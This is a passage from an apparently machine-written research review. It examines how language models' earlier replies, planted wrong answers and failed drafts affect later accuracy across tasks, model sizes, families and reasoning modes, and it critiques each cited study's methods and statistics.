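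To test whether the models' own replies contributed to this loss, the researchers kept the user's messages, replaced every assistant reply except the last with "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the last reply again. Over 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577, a gain of 0.027 (95% interval 0.013 to 0.041). Since the average loss was about 0.19, removing the replies recovered roughly a seventh of it.

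"Acknowledged" is also much shorter than a typical reply, so the gain could come from the shorter input. As a control, Li and colleagues repeated the word until the placeholder had as many words as the original reply. They did this in 264 conversations from all combinations of model and task. In this sample, the short placeholder raised the score by 0.069 and the long one by 0.068.

The gain with the long placeholder (interval 0.027 to 0.110) shows that shortening the input was not the only cause. But the interval for the difference between the two placeholders runs from −0.039 to 0.035, so length could still account for as much as 0.039. That is more than half of the gain in this sample and more than the entire gain in the full set. The lengths were also matched in words rather than tokens, and a long reply made of one repeated word is strange text that may have its own effects.

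The effect varied widely between tasks. Replacing the replies raised the score by 0.223 on Actions and lowered it by 0.133 on code. On database queries it rose by 0.036, with an interval that includes zero, and the other three tasks changed little. Actions and code may differ because early function calls contain guesses about details the user has not yet given, while an early program contains code that later versions can build on. The study doesn't test this. DeepSeek V3.2's score fell by 0.149 when its replies were replaced, while the other four models' scores rose. The overall average gain of 0.027 implies that those four gained about 0.07 on average.

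Four of the tasks have answers that are either right or wrong. In these 1,924 conversations, the placeholder turned 303 of 595 failures into successes (50.9%) and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures (14.7%). More than a quarter of the results changed, but accuracy rose only from 69.1% to 74.7%.

Some of these results would have changed even if the model had answered again with the original history. The researchers compared each new reply with the recorded one and did not report such a rerun, so the number is unknown. Rerunning changes about as many results in each direction, so it could account for all 195 new failures and a similar number of the new successes, but it is unlikely to account for the remaining 108 new successes.

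### Editing one reply at a time

Li and colleagues also replaced single replies and let the model rewrite everything that followed. They made 1,440 such edits in 237 conversations, chosen because the model had done worse in them than when given the whole task in one message. With each conversation weighted equally, 31.5% of the edits raised the score, 57.6% left it unchanged and 10.8% lowered it. The average gain was 0.148. The edited reply's distance from the last message made almost no difference, so the effect does not come mainly from the most recent replies.

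At least one edit helped in 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7%). On tasks with right or wrong answers, at least one edit turned the failure into a success in 76 of 157 conversations (48.4%). These shares are hard to interpret because the researchers selected conversations with poor results, which would tend to improve on a second attempt whatever the edit. Each conversation also had about six chances to improve. If each attempt had a 10% chance of success regardless of the edit, six attempts would produce at least one success 47% of the time.

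A repeatability check shows that chance affected some of the results. For each of 60 conversations, the researchers took the edit with the largest effect and ran it twice more with the same settings. In 43 conversations (71.7%), the result was the same in all three runs, whether the edit helped, hurt or made no difference. In the other 17, it varied even at temperature zero. Because these edits were picked for their large effects, chance is more likely to have contributed to their results than to those of other edits, so the 71.7% does not apply to all 1,440 edits.

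The study also doesn't ask the same question twice, because the early replies respond to an incomplete task. A reply that turns out to be wrong may have been reasonable when the model wrote it. The scores measure whether the final answer is right, not whether it repeats an earlier one. The user's messages also stay fixed, although a real user who got only "Acknowledged" in reply would probably have written something different.

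### Real conversations without the assistant's replies

*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* applies a similar method to 350 real conversations of five to ten exchanges from the public collections WildChat and ShareLM. Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2 each answered the user's messages in two conditions, one with the full history and one with every earlier assistant reply replaced by "[Response provided]". GPT-5 judged which answer was better. In the placeholder condition, a system message explained the placeholders and told the model to focus only on the latest user message. The full-history condition did not include this instruction, so the two conditions differ in more than the earlier replies.

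The result depended on which model had written the earlier replies. Three of the four models gave clearly better answers with the full history when it contained the replies from the original recordings, which came from other models. When the history contained each model's own replies, Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still did better with them, but DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and GPT-OSS-20B did better without them. The recorded replies may have contained fewer mistakes than the smaller models' own replies.

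The results also depended on what the judge was shown. In one analysis, GPT-5 was given only the user's side of the conversation, and for all four models it preferred the answers written without the earlier replies. A judge that can't see those replies can't tell whether an answer fits a message like "The second one is not working", so its preference is weaker evidence on messages that refer to an earlier reply.

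GPT-5 classified 36.4% of messages after the first as new requests that stood on their own, and the models did about equally well on these with and without the history. On 103 mathematics problems revealed piece by piece and scored without a judge, omitting the earlier replies recovered part of the lost accuracy.

The researchers also looked for what they call context pollution, in which an earlier reply introduces an error or a habit that carries over into a later one. In one conversation, a user who had received code for UMAP, a method of plotting complex data, asked for a different method called t-SNE. The model could still see its UMAP code and copied a setting from it that caused a bug. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked 729 replies by GPT-5.2 and flagged 104 of them (14.3%), in 59 of 150 conversations. In 39 of the flagged replies, the largest group, GPT-5.2 kept to an earlier approach despite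 a new instruction, and in another 30 it reused unsuitable code. It repeated a false fact, the category closest to repeating a wrong answer, in only 27 replies, or 3.7% of the total checked.

To check whether conversation length explained the effect, the researchers reran the 96 cases in these three groups. They replaced the earlier assistant turns with equally long passages from random Wikipedia articles, or random Python code for the coding cases, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. Claude Haiku 4.5 no longer flagged any of the 96 replies.

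This is good evidence that length alone does not produce these errors, but the test's design explains part of the result. A model can't carry over a false fact from its earlier replies if those replies are now about something else. The researchers also retested only replies that Claude had flagged, and some of these would probably have passed on a second attempt even with the original history. A random article is also not a neutral substitute. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologized because its earlier replies "were unrelated garbage text". A model that detects something wrong with the conversation may answer more carefully than it would after an ordinary reply of the same length.

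### Histories that include test results

An earlier wrong answer gives a model different evidence when the conversation also includes a verdict on it. Suppose a model gives answer A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. If A is in the history with no comment, the redraw baseline for repeating it is 50%. If the history also shows that A failed a test, a model that accepts the verdict should never repeat A, and should choose B 60% of the time and C 40%. A repeat rate of 30% would be 20 points below the redraw baseline in both cases, but in the second case every repeat would be an avoidable mistake.

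*A-ProS* (Tabassum, Hossain and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding system that provides such verdicts. GPT-4 or GPT-5 writes a program for a competition problem, an online judge tests it, and DeepSeek-R1 suggests how to fix it. On 47 problems, the researchers compared runs that kept the whole conversation with runs that cleared it before each of up to three further attempts. Keeping the conversation reduced the share of repeated errors from 41.8% to 11.8% for GPT-5 and from 40.8% to 14.2% for GPT-4.

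An error counts as repeated here if the judge gives the same type of verdict twice in a row, such as "wrong answer" or "time limit exceeded". A program with a completely different wrong output still counts as a repeat, so these figures are not comparable with the repeat rates for planted answers. Chance matches are also common. On the larger set of 200 problems, about 43% of GPT-5's failures with the same critic were wrong answers and about 23% exceeded the time limit, so two unrelated failures would share a type at least 24% of the time (0.43² + 0.23² ≈ 0.24). For GPT-4, the same calculation gives about a third. If the 47 problems are similar to the larger set, both models repeated errors less often with the history than they would have in independent attempts, which is the opposite of what consistency pressure would produce.

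The prompts in the runs without history still contained the latest verdict and DeepSeek's suggestion, so the comparison mainly measures the value of the rest of the history. The system also cleared DeepSeek's side of the conversation in these runs, which may have made its suggestions worse. With the history, GPT-5 solved 19 problems instead of 14 and GPT-4 solved 12 instead of 8, but neither difference is statistically significant.

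In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, models with 7 and 8 billion parameters sometimes repeated themselves despite feedback. Tabassum and colleagues used much more capable models. When the judge revealed the test that the program had failed, they gave the models that test and the correct output.

Seeing the details of a failed attempt may help a model more than only being told that it failed. Ye, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately on bugs in Python projects in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* After 156 failed attempts by gpt-5.4-mini, a plain retry succeeded 28% of the time, a retry with a notice that the last attempt had failed 31%, and a retry with the transcript of that attempt 43%. The 12-point difference between the transcript and the notice is statistically significant. For the larger gpt-5.4, the difference was 17 points (58% against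 41%), but with only 85 failures it is not significant after correction. The transcript contains both test output and the agent's own steps, so the experiment does not show which of them helped.

Test results left in the conversation after the program has changed can also cause errors. In *Looping Is Not Reliability*, Gao, Yang and Yang (2026) gave Qwen2.5-14B a correct program and asked it for a revision, allowing it to return the program unchanged. The model broke the program in 4 of 135 runs when given current test results, and in 34 when given a failure report from an older, wrong version. In one case, an outdated report led the model to change a correct value of 4 back to the earlier wrong value of 12. The old error returned because the feedback on it was still in the conversation, but an experimenter could easily mistake this for consistency pressure.

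### Averages near zero

Earlier replies can help on some tasks and hurt on others, so their average effect can be close to zero. *Hy-MultiTurn* found both effects when it compared conversations in which a model writes its own replies with fixed conversations written by GPT-5.5, with and without the assistant's replies. In one group of tasks, the fixed replies helped models follow easily overlooked requirements, apparently by restating them, and the benefit disappeared without them. In another group, the models' own intermediate replies lowered their scores.

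The same thing can happen within a single task when a model sees its own answers. The model in the worked example on flip rates gets 70 of 100 questions right. When it is asked again with no history, 10 right answers become wrong and 10 wrong answers become right, so its accuracy is still 70%. If it instead sees its first answers and repeats all of them, its accuracy is also 70%, and comparing overall accuracy shows no effect. Splitting the questions by whether the first answer was right shows two large effects. Seeing the first answers raises accuracy from 86% to 100% on the 70 questions the model first got right and lowers it from 33% to zero on the 30 it first got wrong.

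## How does the effect vary across model families, sizes and reasoning modes?

Reasoning models appear unaffected by earlier errors in one study and badly affected by them in another. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate after a history full of wrong answers as after one with none. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found that Qwen3 models with reasoning lost more than 20 percentage points on average when the prompt contained a failed attempt at the same problem. Both studies also compare models of different sizes.

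### Running totals after planted errors

Sinha and colleagues give a model a list of 100 common words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In every turn the user names one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and replies with only the total. If the user names "alarm" (88), then "coach" (−31), then "could" (25), the correct replies are 88, 57 and 82.

The researchers then write the earlier replies themselves and choose what share of them is wrong. The control is an error-free history of the same length. They measure accuracy at turn 100 for Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all answering without reasoning first.

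Even after an error-free history, these models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. (The paper gives these accuracies only in charts.) Three much larger models, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history but still became less accurate as errors increased. In a caption, Sinha and colleagues write that self-conditioning grows with size. Part of that growth may come from larger models' higher starting accuracy, since a small model that already makes many mistakes has less accuracy to lose.

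A small loss per turn can matter a great deal in a long task. If every step succeeds independently with probability p, the number of steps a model can complete with a 50% chance of no error is

ln 0.5 ÷ ln p

This is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 34 at 98%.

The test shows that models make new errors more often after seeing old ones. It does not measure consistency pressure, because the right total changes every turn and an old wrong total is hardly ever a candidate for the next answer. The scoring covers only the latest addition. For example, if the history gives 60 instead of 57 after "coach", a reply of 85 after "could" counts as right because the model added 25, although the true total is 82.

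With reasoning switched on, the accuracy of the Qwen3 models at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding correct results, may make it less likely to continue a pattern. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may make each turn more independent. The researchers read some of the reasoning and found no references to earlier answers. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's definition of an error. If the last total was 60, a model that ignored it and added everything up again would reply 82, which the definition counts as an error. Either the models used the last total without mentioning it, or the scoring in this test differed from the definition.

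Ordinary step-by-step prompting did not remove the effect in Gemma 3. But Gemma stopped reasoning when its earlier reasoning was missing from the history, so the researchers wrote flawed reasoning to accompany the wrong totals. The Qwen3 models' histories included the totals without any reasoning. The remaining effect in Gemma may come from the flawed reasoning in its history rather than from a weaker kind of reasoning.

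Sinha and colleagues also read descriptions of failed runs by AI agents on three benchmarks and estimated that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are rough because the researchers had no runs with a corrected history for comparison.

### A failed draft of the same problem

Cheng and colleagues test eleven models that all reason before they reply. The problems come from four mathematics competitions (AIME and HMMT, 2024 and 2025), GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Redux (a corrected version of MMLU), CRUXEval-I (a code reasoning test) and the Game of 24 (a number puzzle). The researchers call the loss of accuracy after a failed draft "contextual drag".

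For each problem set, the researchers take drafts from the three best open-weight models and keep only the problems for which those models' answers include at least two right and two wrong ones. This leaves, for example, 10 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 and 132 of the 198 in GPQA Diamond. The researchers then sample 16 answers per problem with no draft, with one failed draft and with two. Each draft appears in the prompt rather than in an assistant turn, and it may come from the tested model or another one. It includes the visible solution but not the reasoning before it. The model is asked to check the draft step by step, give a verdict on it and then solve the problem, reusing any sound ideas.

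The paper reports a typical drop in accuracy of 10–20%, which is in percentage points for most open-weight models on the mathematics sets. On AIME 2024, OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-20B fell from 51.9% to 17.5% after one draft, while GPT-5's accuracy hardly changed. On AIME 2025, GPT-5 fell from 87.5% to 81.7%, a loss of less than one problem because the set has only 13.

These drops are larger than they would be on a full test because the paper uses moderately hard problems. Scores have the most room to move in either direction on problems that a model solves about half the time. If the draft had no effect on the other 20 problems in AIME 2024, GPT-OSS-20B would lose about 11 points on the whole set, not 34. The paper's confidence intervals also look far too narrow. For GPT-OSS-20B on GPQA Diamond, the interval is ±0.14 points for 2,112 answers, but simple random sampling would give about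 ±2 points.

Telling a model to check the draft can lower its accuracy. On HMMT 2025, GPT-OSS-20B scored 58.6% with no draft, 42.3% with a draft but no instruction to check it, and 20.5% with both, so more than half of the loss came from adding the instruction. But on GPQA Diamond, Nemotron-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from NVIDIA, scored higher with the instruction (49.4%) than without it (39.4%).

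### Are larger models more robust or only more accurate?

How the effect varies across models depends on how one measures the loss. The following table averages each model's results over all eight sets, weighted equally. The last column gives the factor by which one failed draft divides the odds of a right answer, p ÷ (1 − p), calculated from the averages.

| Model | No draft | One failed draft | Loss in points | Relative loss | Odds divided by |
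|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 56.0% | 24.2% | 31.8 | 57% | 4.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.9% | 50.4% | 16.5 | 25% | 2.0 |
| Nemotron-7B | 59.3% | 42.0% | 17.4 | 29% | 2.0 |
| Nemotron-32B | 74.4% | 54.9% | 19.5 | 26% | 2.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.3% | 29.4% | 22.9 | 44% | 2.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 61.4% | 39.7% | 21.6 | 35% | 2.4 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 22.8% | 11.4% | 11.4 | 50% | 2.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 25.8% | 12.3% | 13.4 | 52% | 2.5 |

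The larger model in each of the three pairs loses a smaller share of its accuracy, but only the GPT-OSS pair shows a clear advantage for the larger model in percentage points. The two R1 distillations, small models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its R1 model, lose the fewest points, but that loss is about half of their accuracy.

On the odds scale, the effect is a factor of 2.0 to 2.6 for seven of the eight models, and size makes little difference among them. Most of the apparent robustness of the larger Nemotron and Qwen3 models therefore comes from their higher starting accuracy. GPT-OSS-20B falls outside this range, which its unusual reaction to the verification instruction may partly explain. The comparison also somewhat favors weak models, because they receive drafts from stronger ones. On HMMT 2024, the accuracy of R1-Distill-Llama-8B rose from 5% to 7% with one failed draft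 and to 10% with two, perhaps because the drafts contained useful steps.

GPT-5 and the two Gemini models answered only the competition problems. GPT-5's average fell from 86.0% to 83.1%, which means its odds of a correct answer fell by a factor of 1.2. The factor for GPT-OSS-120B on the same problems is 1.8. GPT-5 may therefore be more robust as well as more accurate, but the four sets contain only 60 problems. The Gemini results are doubtful because Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro have identical scores in six of twelve entries, including all three for AIME 2025, which suggests a copying mistake.

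Other tests by size give mixed results. In Gumaan's experiments, the effect shrank as model size increased within the SmolLM2 family. A failed tool call became 3.4 times as probable per token in the model with 135 million parameters, 2.5 times at 360 million and 2.0 times at 1.7 billion. But the factor was 2.6 for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 4.3 for Qwen3-0.6B, which are almost the same size, so a model's family or generation can matter more than its size.

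*Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026) compares retrying Python problems from MBPP+ with and without the failed program in view. Models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters solved more problems without it. Showing the failed program lowered the success rate by 6.1 points, but showing two solved examples from other tasks did not lower it, so the extra code alone did not cause the drop. At 7 billion parameters, the results were about the same either way. Larger models may still repeat their errors even when their success rate is unaffected. In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It*, Qwen3-8B repeated most of its errors on MBPP+.

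Size seems to help more when the error is in the model's current reply. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025), researchers put errors into a model's reasoning and let it continue. Success rates fell by an average of 78.1 points in models with fewer than 30 billion parameters and by 41.7 in larger ones, excluding DeepSeek-R1, which had no meaningful loss. In a similar test, Tsui found a blind spot that was consistent across families and scales. The two findings are compatible because the blind spot is based on the ratio of a model's accuracy when the error is in its own reply to its accuracy when the error is in the user's message. If a larger model is more accurate in both cases, the ratio need not change.

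### Similar mistakes in the Game of 24

Cheng and colleagues mostly measure accuracy, which does not distinguish repeated mistakes from confusion. On MMLU-Redux, however, seven of the eight open-weight models scored below the chance level of 25% after two failed drafts, although all eight scored between 37% and 71% with no draft. Like the low GPQA scores that Nam and colleagues report, this suggests a pull toward particular wrong options, unless many replies contained no readable answer.

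The Game of 24 allows a closer comparison. The player combines four numbers with the basic arithmetic operations to make 24, using each number once. An answer can be drawn as a tree, with the numbers at the ends of the branches and an operation at each fork. Tree edit distance counts the insertions, deletions and relabelings needed to turn one tree into another. For example, a failed draft might be (6 × 4) × (2 + 1), which makes 72. Changing the plus to a minus gives a correct solution at a distance of 1. Another solution, (6 + 2) × (4 − 1), is at a distance of 4.

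When the models were given a draft, their answers were closer to it than when they answered without one. This remained true when the researchers removed the permission to reuse sound ideas. The closeness shows that the draft influences the structure of the new solution, but it doesn't necessarily mean the solution is wrong, as the example illustrates.

### Drafts labeled as wrong

Telling a model that a draft is wrong should help if the model repeats the draft's mistakes only because it fails to notice them. Cheng and colleagues repeatedly stated that the draft's final answer was incorrect and told the model not to copy it. They report that accuracy still fell on most tasks, but the averages over the eight sets differ greatly between model families.

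In these results, how much the warning label helped depended more on a model's family than on its size. The label reduced the loss from 19 points to 3 for Nemotron-32B, from 17 to 4 for Nemotron-7B, from 22 to 6 for Qwen3-32B and from 23 to 10 for Qwen3-8B. GPT-OSS-20B still lost 21 points with the label, compared with 32 without it. GPT-OSS-120B lost 19, slightly more than the 17 it lost without the label. On AIME 2024, GPT-OSS-120B's accuracy was 66% with no draft, 44% with an unlabeled draft and 25% with a labeled one.

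On multiple-choice questions, a reliable warning that the earlier answer was wrong rules out one option, so a model that fully recovers should score above its fresh accuracy. Five of six models did so on MMLU-Redux, by 4 to 13 points. On GPQA Diamond, which also has four options, all six scored below their fresh accuracy.

In runs where the model correctly judged an unlabeled draft to be incorrect, Nemotron-32B scored 93% on AIME 2024, up from 84% with no draft, while GPT-OSS-20B scored 28%, down from 52%. Selecting runs with correct verdicts tends to favor easier problems and better attempts, which makes GPT-OSS-20B's drop more striking.

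### Why reasoning helps in one test and not in the other

Both studies tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched on, so a difference between models cannot explain the conflict. The tests differ in at least four ways.

| | Running total | Contextual drag |
|---|---|---|
| What the model has to do | A new step | The same problem again |
| Place of the error | Earlier assistant turns | A draft in the prompt |
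| Form of the error | A bare number | A full written solution |
| Request | Only the new total | A check of the draft, then a solution |

Reusing a whole approach probably explains an important part of the difference. A wrong total gives the model no method to follow, and adding 25 to 60 takes the same work as adding 25 to 57. A failed solution includes a way to set up the problem, and a model that adopts that setup may repeat the mistake even if it recalculates every step.

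Huang and Zhang planted wrong answers with and without a derivation and found that written reasoning also makes an error harder to reject. Sinha and colleagues found that the effect persisted in Gemma 3 when the history contained flawed reasoning, which is consistent with this.

Where the error appears is a less likely explanation. Kumaran and colleagues and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models favor answers that appear to be their own. This suggests that a draft in the prompt would have a weaker effect, but the draft had the stronger effect on reasoning models.

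Task difficulty may explain some of the conflict, even if the underlying influence is equally strong. One failed draft divides Qwen3-32B's odds of a right answer by about 2.4. That would lower its accuracy from 60% to 38% on a harder problem, but only from 99% to 97.6% on an easy addition, a drop that would be hard to see in a chart based on 100 runs. A model that looked "unaffected" in the running-total test could therefore have started with accuracy too high for the effect to show.

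An experiment could separate these explanations by using one set of problems and varying one element at a time. The same wrong answer would appear in an assistant turn in some trials and in the prompt in others, with and without the full solution, and every request for a new answer would use the same wording. Each model would also be tested with reasoning on and off. Cheng and colleagues tested only reasoning models, and Sinha and colleagues compared the two modes only on new steps, so neither study shows whether reasoning makes a model less likely to repeat its answer to the same question.

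### Do false claims spread faster in larger models?

*Reliability Scales Inversely* appears to show that the problem gets worse as models get larger. The study examines long factual replies written without reasoning by Qwen3, OLMo-3 and Llama-3 models. A Claude model with web search checks each claim. For Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, the study compares how often unsupported claims follow other unsupported claims with how often they follow supported ones.

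In the smallest model, 74% of claims that follow a supported claim are unsupported. The rate after an unsupported claim is 1.08 times as high, or about 80%. In the largest model, the first rate is 29% and the second is 1.71 times as high, or about 50%. The largest model makes fewer unsupported claims overall, but the gap between the two rates grows from about 6 points to 21. Part of this growth is unavoidable, because a rate that starts at 74% can rise by at most 26 points, which limits the ratio to 1.35.

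The study also measures how much the rate of false claims rises between the start and the end of a reply. On LongFact++, a set of open-ended factual prompts, the rate rises by roughly 9 points in Qwen3-0.6B, from 63%, and by roughly 17 points in Qwen3-32B, from 11%. These are relative increases of 14% and 153%. The 4B model has the largest increase in points on this benchmark, about 23, while the 32B model has the largest increase in the family on the other two benchmarks. Even so, the 32B model's rate at the end of a LongFact++ reply is less than half the smallest model's rate at the start.

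These figures don't measure consistency pressure, because the model never receives the same question twice, each claim differs from the one before, and the study has no fresh condition. It is also hard to tell whether one false claim caused the next, because difficult subjects can produce runs of errors, as in the conversations of Simhi and colleagues. To reduce the influence of the topic, the researchers compare only replies that contain both kinds of claim, but difficulty can still vary within a reply, such as a biography that covers a well-documented career and an obscure childhood.

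In a further experiment in the study, a stronger model steers the choice of words after a false claim, which reduces later false claims by 35% to 74%. Because the original false claim stays in the text, rather than being replaced with a true one as in the work by Sadi and colleagues, the experiment can't show how much its presence contributed to later false claims.

### Differences between families

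Model families rank differently on different tests. In Nam and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost the least accuracy on spatial reasoning but changed its stance the most on controversial claims. When Li and colleagues replaced five models' earlier replies with a placeholder, only DeepSeek V3.2 did worse. In SycoLens, Claude Haiku 4.5 was much more likely than Claude Sonnet 5 to change its answers on the counter problems.

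Starting accuracy can distort comparisons between families just as it does comparisons by size. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, revealed 48 mathematics problems piece by piece and compared conversations with and without the model's own replies. Keeping the replies lowered accuracy from 89.6% to 68.8% for GPT-4o-mini and from 95.8% to 85.4% for Llama-4 Scout. GPT-4o-mini lost twice as many percentage points as Llama-4 Scout, but the odds of a right answer fell by a factor of 3.9 in both models. Mistral-7B fell from 35.4% to 6.3%, which lowered its odds by a factor of about 8. It often kept saying it needed more information after it had received everything, so part of its loss came from repeating a type of reply rather than a wrong answer. Only the results for GPT-4o-mini and Mistral-7B are statistically significant.

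*Hy-MultiTurn* provides some evidence that reasoning helps in longer conversations. In the group of tasks where models' own replies lower their scores, 17 models averaged 61.3% with those replies in the history and 75.1% with only the user's messages. DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning scored 73.5% and 73.4%, and the smaller V4 Flash 67.4% and 67.3%. Removing their own replies barely changed these two models' scores, as one would expect if reasoning removes self-conditioning. However, both models are from the same family, so something else about DeepSeek's training could also explain the result. In another comparison on the same benchmark, reasoning generally helped with memory and with carrying out tasks, but made almost no difference when the model had to refrain from an action.

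### Tests on the newest models

Research published late in 2026 often uses older models. Şenol's November paper tests GPT-4o-mini, Llama-4 Scout and Mistral-7B and, in a second experiment, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), an October follow-up to the running-total experiment, uses the same Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) test more recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.6. They stop an agent after it has stored a wrong value, edit the record of its actions and let a model continue. In one version, they rewrite the agent's own action so that it appears to have stored the correct value, while the stored value stays wrong. If the models simply copied values from earlier actions,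 this should have helped, but it lowered the share of remaining targets that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 together got right from 50% to 44%. A note that gave the same correct value and pointed out the mistake raised the share to 66%, compared with 51% after a neutral note.

A second test, run on all eight models in the study, varies whether the record includes a report that a database entry succeeded and whether the entry actually exists. In six of the eight models, a report of success helped more when the entry existed, though the result was least clear for GPT-4o-mini. The newer models evidently rely on the recorded account of past actions. But the record usually came from another model, and no model answered the same question with and without a planted answer, so the study does not measure consistency pressure.

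SycoLens is the closest test for the current Claude, GPT and Gemini families, but it does not repeat the question, and its newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered only the moral questions. No published test of recent Grok, Kimi or DeepSeek models seems to both repeat the question after a planted answer and include a matched control. The available Mistral results come mainly from a 7-billion-parameter model. No study of any family appears to compare the same model with reasoning on and off using the same repeated question.
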